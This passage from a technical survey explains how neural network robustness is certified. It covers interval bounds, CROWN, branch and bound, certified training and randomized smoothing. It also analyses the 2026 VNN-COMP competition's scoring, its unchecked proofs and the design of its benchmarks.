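Mangal and colleagues work out what certified accuracy on a test set implies about other pictures. They assume that pictures from different classes always lie at least 2ε apart and that no change within ε alters what a picture shows. Under those assumptions, certified accuracy over the whole population the test images come from is a lower limit on the classifier's accuracy against any attacker who stays within ε. The measured figure estimates that limit from a sample, and with 10,000 images the estimate is accurate to about one percentage point. It gives no assurance about pictures of a different kind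 from the test set. A deployed system could instead run the certifier on each new picture and decline to answer when the proof fails, but then the certifier has to be fast.

### Failed attacks are weak evidence

The standard way to look for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). The program computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the classifier's error, changes the pixels slightly in those directions, moves the image back into the permitted region if it has left, and repeats.

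*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows how testing a network by attacking it can mislead. The attack altered an image of a handwritten eight within a limit of ε = 0.1, taking 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. The small network still classified the worst image it found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limit that the network classifies as a two.

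In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 published defences against adversarial examples that later researchers showed to be weaker than first reported. Each had looked robust until somebody tried a better attack, so researchers had reason to want a proof that covered every possible attack.

### Interval bounds and the cost of depth

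The cheapest way to reason about a whole region is to carry a range for each number through the network. Suppose each input to a layer lies within r of a midpoint μ. If the layer computes Wx + b, each output lies within r′ of a midpoint μ′, where

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

and |W| is the table of weights with all minus signs removed. A ReLU unit never decreases when its input increases, so the program simply applies it to the lower and upper limits. If the lower limit on the correct class's score ends up above the upper limit on every other score, the network is locally robust at that image. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

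Its weakness is that it forgets how numbers are related. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a two-variable example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

Both y₁ and y₂ can be anything from −2 to 2, so interval arithmetic puts z in [−4, 4]. But z equals 2x₁, so its exact range is [−2, 2]. For z to reach 4, y₁ and y₂ would both have to equal 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

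The error compounds. If further layers repeat the same sum and difference, each layer doubles the interval limits, while the true range doubles only every second layer:

| Layers | True range of each output | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| 10 | −32 to 32 | −1,024 to 1,024 |
| 20 | −1,024 to 1,024 | −1,048,576 to 1,048,576 |

Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that, in general, the width of the bounds after k layers grows like ρ^k, where ρ (the spectral radius of |W|) measures how strongly the weights stretch their inputs when each weight is replaced by its absolute value. For an ordinary network with many layers, the final bounds are usually far too wide to prove anything.

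### CROWN: lines instead of boxes

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which keeps track of these relations. It traps each unit between two straight lines. If the input z to a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. CROWN starts from the output it wants to bound and works backwards, replacing each unit with one of its two lines. For a lower limit, it uses the lower line wherever the unit's output enters with a positive sign and the upper line wherever it enters with a negative sign. At the end it has a single linear expression in the original pixels, a·x′ + b. For an ℓ∞ region around x, the smallest value of that expression is

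a·x + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|),

which takes almost no time to compute. In the two-variable example CROWN substitutes back, finds z = 2x₁, and gets the exact range.

With ReLU units the answer is no longer exact. The toy network proved by hand earlier computes y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Bounding its two terms separately gives y ≤ 1, although y never exceeds 0. For an upper limit, CROWN uses the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second, whose input lies between −2 and 1:

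y ≤ −2λx₁ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3.

At λ = 1/6 the x₁ terms cancel and the right-hand side is (2 − x₂)/3, so y ≤ 2/3. A poor slope gives a looser bound, such as y ≤ 7/3 at λ = 1. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore searches automatically for a good slope for each unit.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CROWN, could bound networks of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core, whereas Reluplex could take hours to find the exact safe radius for a network of 300 units. CROWN's radius is safe but often smaller than the true one, though in deep networks its bounds are still much tighter than interval bounds. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with intervals in MNIST networks whose layers were 256 units wide. The output limits changed by up to 5.6 in networks with four layers and up to 792 in networks with six.

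### Branch and bound

When the limits are too loose to settle a property, a complete verifier splits the problem. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex and its rivals were all versions of one procedure, branch and bound. Let m(x′) be the correct class's lead over the best of the others. For each region still on its list, the program does the following:

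1. It computes a lower limit on m over the region. If the limit is above zero, the region contains no counterexample and the program discards it.
2. Otherwise it tries some actual inputs from the region. If any of them gives m ≤ 0, that input is a counterexample and the search is over.
3. If neither step settles the matter, it splits the region in two and puts both parts on the list.

An empty list means the property holds. Seeing the older tools this way let Bunel and colleagues improve the bounds and the splitting rules separately, and the resulting method was almost a hundred times faster than the previous best.

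A verifier can split either the ranges of the inputs or the on/off states of the units. Splitting inputs works well when there are five inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving every input range once would produce 2^3072 pieces, so verifiers of image networks usually split the unit states.

In the toy network, splitting only the second unit is enough to prove y ≤ 0. If that unit is off, y ≤ −2λx₁, and choosing λ = 0 gives y ≤ 0. If it is on, y ≤ −2λx₁ + x₁ − x₂, and choosing λ = ½ gives y ≤ −x₂, which is never above 0. CROWN's lines bound the first unit tightly enough in both cases that the program doesn't need to split it.

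The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, builds the consequences of each split into the bound calculation, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. Better bounds can also make splitting unnecessary. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a bounding method that, without splitting, certifies more images on a group of CIFAR-10 networks than strong branch-and-bound tools given 150 seconds per image.

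### Training networks to suit the proof

Progress came partly from faster search and partly from training networks to suit the verification method. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) describes two fast methods that certified fewer than 10% of images unless the network had been trained with that method in mind. One of them is exact when no ReLU unit changes state inside the region being verified. In a network trained for it, about 20% of the hidden units changed state around a typical image, compared with 75% in a network trained for the other method.

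Certified training makes provability one of the goals of training. Gowal and colleagues used plain interval bounds. For each training image they computed a worst-case list of scores, taking the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. They then adjusted the weights to reduce

κ · (error on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (error on the worst-case scores).

Training had to introduce the second goal gradually. It started with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and then lowered κ to ½ while raising ε to its target.

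Training with interval bounds leads to weights for which those bounds are fairly tight. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy rose from the previous best of 80.68% to 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it rose from 21.78% to 32.04%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and whose images were shrunk here to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy was only 6.13% at ε = 1/255, but nobody had previously certified so large a network with a result better than guessing.

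It is odd that the loosest bounds should work best, and more elaborate methods had seemed the natural way forward. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes the success of intervals to their being easier to optimise, and describes a division of labour in which trainers use intervals and verifiers use tighter bounds. Newer training methods mix interval bounds with attacks. One of them, MTL-IBP, reduces

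(1 − α) · (error on an attacked image) + α · (error on the worst-case scores),

so that a small α puts only light pressure on the network to be easy to bound. It then falls to branch and bound to supply the proofs that intervals alone would miss.

Some of the reported progress came from comparing newer methods with older ones that had been tuned less carefully. When *CTBENCH* (2024) tuned both with equal care, the newer methods lost much of their lead.

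Another approach limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the correct class leads every other class by at least m, and no lead can shrink by more than K per unit of distance the input moves, then no input change smaller than m/K can change the predicted class. Mangal and colleagues favour building this limit into training. They prove that if the classes are far enough apart, some function with this limit is both perfectly accurate and robust. The proof does not provide a way to find that function, and in practice making a network robust still lowers its accuracy considerably.

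### What the best certified classifiers achieved in 2026

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called "Challenging Certified Training", proposed by Konstantin Kaulen. Its six networks, all trained with MTL-IBP, represent the state of the art. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network and allowed 1,000 seconds for each. TinyImageNet, the second data set, has 200 classes. Ladner and colleagues give these results, with radii in the ℓ∞ distance:

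| Data set and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

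In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each, which amounts to almost 35 days of computing without an answer.

At a radius of 8/255, computing time is hardly the obstacle. Even if every unfinished check on the normal network had ended in a proof, its certified accuracy would be only 36.83%. The network classifies 57.19% of the images correctly, so roughly one test image in five is classified correctly but has a real adversarial example nearby. Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 32.04% at this radius in 2018, and the best figure in the table is less than four points higher.

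At 2/255, the verifier matters more. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, at 60.28%, but finishing its remaining checks could raise that to as much as 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the normal network. It is therefore not yet known which network is more robust.

The loss of accuracy is also large. Ordinary classifiers label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the networks trained for 8/255 label fewer than 60% correctly even when the images are unaltered. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes robustness to small perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

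### Randomized smoothing

All the methods so far examine the inside of the network, and so they struggle as networks grow. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers. It builds a new classifier g out of an existing one, f, by adding random noise to the picture many times and taking the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability of f(x + δ) = c is largest.

Here δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that no change with an ℓ₂ length below

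R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer of g. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

The formula works because the noisy copies of nearby pictures overlap. If an attacker moves the picture a distance d, its cloud of noisy copies also moves by d but still overlaps the old cloud. For any f, this shift cannot reduce pA below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). With only two classes, the answer is safe as long as this bound stays above one half, which gives R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 0.5, the safe radius is 0.64 at pA = 0.9 and 1.16 at pA = 0.99. More noise increases the radius for a given pA, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise.

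Nobody can compute pA exactly for a real network, so the program estimates it from random samples and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers usually demand at least 99.9% confidence. At that level, the largest radius the two-class formula can certify with 1,000 noisy copies is about 2.5σ, even if every copy receives the same label. With 100,000 copies, it is about 3.8σ. Processing so many copies takes a lot of computation, and tests on ImageNet typically cover only 1% of the validation images.

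Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet. A full-size picture has 150,528 colour values. Within that radius, an attacker could change one value by half its range, or every value by about a third of a brightness step.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the underlying network f may be as fragile as before. It also guarantees only that g's prediction stays the same within a certain radius, not that the prediction is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the same procedure certifies the wrong answer.

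### Who would attack with invisible noise?

Many papers presented robustness to small perturbations as a matter of security. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who is given a randomly chosen picture and can change it by at most ε. They could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker has to make the change undetectable.

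Real attackers aren't limited to making small changes to an existing image. A spammer composes an image from scratch. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, since the viewers won't mind. The most common example in the papers was a stop sign with subtle alterations that fool a self-driving car, but a vandal can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and the car has to handle missing signs anyway.

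A small ε is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change under any of these distances. Gilmer and colleagues tested an MNIST defence that nobody had broken within its permitted region of ε = 0.3. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit legible, and typically needed six tries to produce an error.

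In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. Any defence that lowers accuracy on such pictures makes this attack easier. The 2026 network has a standard accuracy of 57.19%, so the attack would take between two and three pictures on average.

Co-author Ian Goodfellow dissented on this point in the paper, arguing that the number of mistakes matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them at will and use them against many systems. How much accuracy to give up should then depend on how often attackers appear. In one comparison he cites, a defended network became the better choice once attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

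Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement, because a classifier that invisible noise can fool is also unsafe against an attacker with more freedom. They also doubt that anyone can formalise the broader property. If a second network judges whether two pictures look alike, an attacker can try to fool both networks at once. Methods developed for small perturbations also extend to some other changes. To cover rotations, for example, a verifier can bound the angle instead of the pixels. The 2026 competition has a benchmark of this type for camera movements, but the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

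There are also scientific reasons for the work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the gap between human and machine performance on altered images as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. Rando and colleagues accept that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, but they say the fixed region lets researchers compare methods numerically.

That last purpose is close to the original one. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Goodfellow and others proposed small perturbations as a toy problem because it was easy to score, and hoped that solutions would generalise. By 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the score and did not carry over to other attacks. Mangal and colleagues cite later work in which robustness to small changes did improve robustness to other kinds of change. These gains are experimental findings about particular networks, and the certificates do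 not guarantee them. There is therefore a much stronger case for using local robustness to test verification methods than for treating a certificate as evidence that a deployed classifier is secure.

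## What does VNN-COMP measure, and how has it shaped the field?

Verifiers are hard to compare when each research group tests its own program on its own networks and computers. VNN-COMP began in 2020 to give these groups common tasks. According to Ladner and colleagues, it was also meant to help shape the field's direction.

In 2021 the organisers adopted standard file formats, ONNX for trained networks and VNN-LIB for specifications. They run every tool themselves on rented Amazon computers. Each team picks one of three machines that cost the same to rent: one has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the others have a graphics card but fewer processors. Since 2024 the tasks have been split into a regular track and an extended track. Fast answers earned extra points until *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, when the organisers began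 scoring all correct answers within the time limit equally. Seven tools competed that year and 13 in 2026, while the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24.

### How tools earn points

An instance is one network with one specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours, which is why each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries gets 116 seconds. Two of the regular benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this cap, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. The cap keeps the cost of renting machines down, but it also means that a proof that takes a day cannot earn credit.

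A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. It earns nothing if it answers "unknown" or runs out of time. The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100.

A score of 100 therefore means that no other tool did better, and a tool can earn it while leaving many instances unsolved. On the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by settling 38 of 60 instances, and a tool that settled 33 scored 86.8. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by finding counterexamples for 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved any property.

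Every benchmark has equal weight in the final score. One called safeNLP, which concerns small classifiers of sentences, has 1,080 of the 3,373 regular instances but counts no more than a benchmark with 12. Total counts and final scores can therefore rank the tools differently, as these results for the 2026 regular track show:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of instances settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | Score (maximum 2,400) |
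|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 52.7% | 1 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 60.7% | 0 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 49.7% | 0 | 984.5 |
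| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 | 665.3 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 46.2% | 10 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 40.9% | 58 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 16.6% | 2 | 450.8 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 7.5% | 955 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances and Vibecheck 3,108, well ahead of PyRAT's 2,679.

### A simple baseline and a tool written by AI

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple to find out how much of the competition a basic program could solve. It first attacks the network with projected gradient descent. If the attack fails, it tries CROWN's bounds and then α-CROWN's, and it returns "unknown" if both sets of bounds are too loose. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on the machine without a graphics card.

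SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A standard attack exposes most of the false properties in these benchmarks, so the more elaborate tools lead mainly because they prove more of the true ones. Kaulen also wanted to identify benchmarks that had become too easy to distinguish good tools from mediocre ones. On one of these, for malware detection, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 instances.

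Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation, α-CROWN's adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers), with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards that Wehbe and Bak think may be new. Vibecheck beat α,β-CROWN on two benchmarks and had no answers marked wrong.

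The methods that Vibecheck draws on took years of research to develop, but turning them into a competitive program evidently no longer takes a large team. The competition's public tasks and automatic scoring probably helped, because they let a coding agent check its work after every change. This is an inference from how such agents work, and Ladner and colleagues do not report how much each factor contributed.

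### Nobody checks the proofs

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, a valid counterexample decides which answer is correct. A tool can report that it has proved a property without submitting the proof, and the organisers count the answer as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. They would like to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

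SobolBox benefited from this rule. It runs the network on inputs spread evenly through the permitted region, searches around those that produced the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may have missed a violation. The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs, 115 of them on ACAS Xu. Other tools had proved every ACAS Xu property that holds, so those 115 verdicts were right, but SobolBox had reached them only by testing.

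On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, whereas α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools as a result. ACT may be right about all 200 properties, but its score does not confirm this. The organisers penalised ACT ten times elsewhere in the competition.

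The published penalty totals combine wrong verdicts with missing counterexamples, so readers cannot tell from them how often a tool called an unsafe network safe. According to Agate's developer, David Shriver, many of its 955 penalties came from a late programming error that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on safeNLP. Its 963 correct answers there earned 9,630 points, but the penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to −3,270, which counts as zero.

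### Counterexamples on the edge

Even a counterexample can be disputed if it lies very close to the boundary. Until 2026 the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input must lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit the input 1.00005 as a counterexample. Its answer would count as correct, and so would that of a tool that had proved the property.

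The stricter 2026 rule excludes such cases, because 1.00005 lies outside the permitted inputs. The organisers also recompute each counterexample's output, always using the same version of the software that runs ONNX networks. Another version or processor may round differently, so a violation that appears on a team's machine can disappear on the organisers', or the reverse. Using a single version makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish whether a counterexample is valid on every computer.

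Proofs have a similar problem when they assume exact real arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but don't extend this claim to graphics cards.

### Tests with known answers

Designers can catch more errors by building instances whose answers they already know. The SAT ReLU benchmark, for example, contains 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, translated into networks much as in the NP-completeness proof. CORA received one penalty on it and SuperSimple received 14.

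SoundnessBench is built with counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. SuperSimple, which found many counterexamples on other benchmarks, found none here, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. But α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the competition on this benchmark, which its own team had designed. That mistake cut its points from 590 to 440 and gave Vibecheck first place. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. On an ordinary benchmark, a false proof could easily go unnoticed if the counterexample were this hard to find.

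Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach and built 225 instances in which the property holds. One of their constructions uses pairs of ReLU units such as

ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s − 1).

The difference between the two units' outputs can never be negative, because the first unit always receives the larger input. But if s lies between −2 and 2 and a verifier bounds the units separately, the first is at least 0 and the second at most 1, so the verifier can prove only that the difference is at least −1. A network with many such pairs is robust for a simple reason, yet a verifier may have to check a great many cases to prove it.

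Another construction starts with a small network and uses mixed-integer programming to calculate r, the size of the smallest input change that alters the network's answer. The property holds at any radius below r, so setting the radius to 0.999r makes it barely hold.

Troxell and colleagues ran five tools on an ordinary server without using graphics cards, with ten minutes per instance:

| Tool | Proved | False counterexamples | No answer in time | Error or unsupported network |
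|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many of the eight false counterexamples, including cases at 0.999r, to numerical tolerances. False counterexamples can mislead a developer, but anyone can expose them by rerunning the network accurately.

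False proofs are more dangerous, and these 225 instances cannot reveal them because "proved" is always the right answer. Troxell and colleagues found one source of false proofs in a separate test that set the radius above r. A classifier isn't robust if any wrong class can overtake the right one. A popular but unnamed verifier checked the classes one by one and, under certain settings, returned only the last class's result. It would therefore report a network as robust even if "dog" could overtake the correct class, "cat", as long as the last class checked, "ship", could not. Its developers have since fixed the error.

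The answers are less certain for 22 of the 225 instances, whose networks compute polynomials. For these, Troxell and colleagues checked the property by searching for a violation from 50 random starting points. This is strong evidence, but like SobolBox's test, it doesn't prove that the property holds.

The ranking of the tools also changed with the type of problem. On the instances near the exact radius, NeuralSAT proved 27 of 31 and α,β-CROWN proved 19. On another type, in which many units can switch state but never in certain combinations, PyRAT proved all 14 and NeuralSAT proved 6. The winner of a competition therefore depends partly on which problems it includes.

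### What the file format left out

For years, the VNN-LIB 1.0 format ruled out some properties, such as those that compare two runs. It assumed one network with one input and one output, and a specification could only set limits on those.

Monotonicity is such a property. An estimator of how long an engine part will last might have to satisfy the condition that more wear never increases the estimate. For two inputs a and b that are the same except that aᵢ ≤ bᵢ, the condition is

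f(a) ≥ f(b).

To express this in version 1.0, researchers had to merge two copies of the network into one larger network. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier can't recognize the halves as copies, so it can't reuse results about one for the other. They also object that the merged file differs from the one that will run in practice.

Version 2.0 makes the merging unnecessary. The label "equal-to" marks two uses of the same network, as monotonicity requires, and "isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same layout but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A specification can also refer to values inside a network and to several inputs of different kinds, such as an image and a list of facts about it.

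The new version also defines precisely what a query means. The old one had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants, and it could not indicate whether a network's numbers were exact or rounded. In version 2.0, a user can declare the numbers "real", which explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be unsound. This records the assumption in the specification but does not make the proof any safer.

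Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks in 2026 used these features. On the "isomorphic" one, α,β-CROWN proved 46 of 50 properties and found counterexamples to the other four. On the "monotonic" one, all 50 properties were false, and four tools found every counterexample. The organisers had not yet received a description of either benchmark, so it is unclear whether the 50 violations come from faults in the networks or from a condition the networks had no reason to meet, as with property 2 in 2017.

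VNN-LIB cannot express some properties directly. ML4ACOPF, a benchmark about electricity grids, checks whether a network's proposed power flows obey physical constraints that involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no such functions, so the benchmark builds the constraints into the network. Version 2.0 still offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

### Who chooses the tasks, and how they change them

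Anyone can follow the discussion of proposed benchmarks on the competition's public website, but the teams that enter tools vote on which track each benchmark goes into. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it. One vote is enough for the extended track, and every proposal in 2026 received at least one.

People or groups with a tool in the competition also supplied at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, one of them jointly with researchers at Northeastern University.

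Benchmark designers often simplify a system before submitting it. NN4Sys includes networks that predict where a database has stored a record. The original design uses a tree of networks, where one network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers could not readily handle this switching, so the designers trained a single larger network for the benchmark. Another benchmark uses a version of YOLO, a program that finds objects in pictures, with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. The property requires only that at least one of the predicted boxes still identifies the object.

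The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns a controller for a small drone. The drone's equations of motion contain non-linear functions other than ReLU, so the designers trained a small ReLU network to approximate the equations. A proof then establishes that the controller stabilises the approximation. Extending that proof to the original equations would also require a bound on the approximation's error.

The choice of test instances also affects the results. For the benchmarks based on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs, the designers removed images that plain CROWN could certify. For Challenging Certified Training, Kaulen picked ten test images per network according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, including three it had failed to finish. The tool had settled 95% of the full set of checks, but it settled only 63% of the instances in the competition, where the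 time limit averaged six minutes. Neither figure estimates how often the tool would succeed on networks in general.

VNN-COMP reuses old benchmarks each year, and 15 of the 24 regular ones have names dating them to 2022–2024. Some no longer separate the leading tools. On LinearizeNN, which involves steering an aircraft on a taxiway, nine of the 13 tools settled every instance.

ReluSplitter gives old tasks a second life by rewriting the network so that it computes the same function in a form that is harder to verify. The principle is easy to see with a unit whose input z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always on and simply returns z, so a verifier has nothing to split. But z is also equal to

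2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both of these units change state when z passes 2. ReluSplitter uses changes of this general kind to turn stable units into unstable ones. In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 of its instances, while SuperSimple managed 52.

### Does the field verify only what its tools can handle?

These practices invite the charge that researchers have shaped the tasks to fit the tools. The designers' own descriptions partly support this charge, since they say they shrank networks, removed awkward operations and chose instances according to what existing verifiers could do. The resulting proof may therefore apply only to a substitute for the system that somebody wanted to verify.

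It is harder to show that the voters favour easy tasks. They put the traffic-sign benchmark in the regular track, although only three tools settled any of its instances. They also put LSNC-ReLU in that track, although only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. But all four benchmarks that need VNN-LIB 2.0 went to the extended track. Perhaps many teams had not yet adapted their tools to it, but the organisers give no reasons for the votes.

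α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all 17 regular benchmarks that other people proposed, so its win did not depend on benchmarks from its own developers. The only three on which it scored below 100 were ones its developers had proposed: SoundnessBench, the vision transformers and TinyImageNet.

Results on fixed problems also give good evidence of progress. In 2017 Reluplex left five ACAS Xu queries unsettled and needed hours for some of the others. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 queries within 116 seconds each. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement. The gap between SuperSimple and the leading tools suggests that better algorithms also contributed, although the tools ran on different machines.

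It is uncertain how much of this progress the competition caused, but it gave researchers shared files, a public record of results and a reason to correct mistakes. Its yearly scores are less useful for measuring progress, because the tasks, the entrants and the best tool's points all change. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks that track improvement from year to year, and they want teams to tune their tools less for particular tasks.

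Some outside users have submitted their own problems. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, with conditions on robustness, monotonicity and the range of plausible estimates. In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 instances. The company says it offered the benchmark to give verification researchers a realistic aviation problem, and that regulators will want this kind of evidence before they approve such networks.

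## Which features of these tasks made proof possible?

Verifiers now settle every ACAS Xu query within two minutes, but they still leave many questions about small image classifiers open. The tasks they have handled well, from aircraft controllers to competition benchmarks, share most of these five features:

- The specification leaves only a few inputs free to vary, or lets them vary only within a tiny region.
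- The input set covers the cases that people care about.
- The output condition is a formula.
- The property concerns a single run of the network, or a system that follows known equations between runs.
- The network is small, or its trainers made it easy to bound.

Covering the cases of interest makes a proof more useful but usually harder to find, while the other four features make verification easier. Designers often adapted benchmarks to existing tools, so the results show which combinations of features worked, but not whether each feature is necessary.

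### Few free inputs

The effective input dimension of a specification is the number of input quantities that are free to vary. A photograph may have thousands of pixel values, but a specification that fixes all but four of them has an effective input dimension of four.

When few inputs can vary, a verifier can cut the input set into small boxes and bound the output on each one, and the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink. For the toy network y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), bounding the two terms separately over the whole input set gives only y ≤ 1. If the range of x₁, from −1 to 1, is cut into ten slices of width 0.2, the same method gives y ≤ 0 on nine slices and y ≤ 0.2 on the slice from 0 to 0.2. Halving that slice, and then four more times halving the piece that starts at 0, proves that y never exceeds 0.01.

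The number of boxes to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs that need slicing. Ten slices per input make 100,000 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, and a program that checks a thousand boxes a second would finish in under two minutes. For an MNIST image with all 784 pixels free, ten slices per pixel make 10^784 boxes, and even two slices per pixel make about 10^236. Real verifiers need fewer boxes because they split only where the bounds are too loose, but with hundreds of free inputs there would still be far too many to check.

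Having few inputs also limits how many on/off patterns can occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs. The first line cuts the plane into two pieces, the second adds at most two more, the third at most three, and so on. A thousand lines therefore make at most 500,501 pieces, each with its own pattern, out of about 10^301 conceivable patterns. With 784 inputs, the same kind of count rules out almost none of those patterns.

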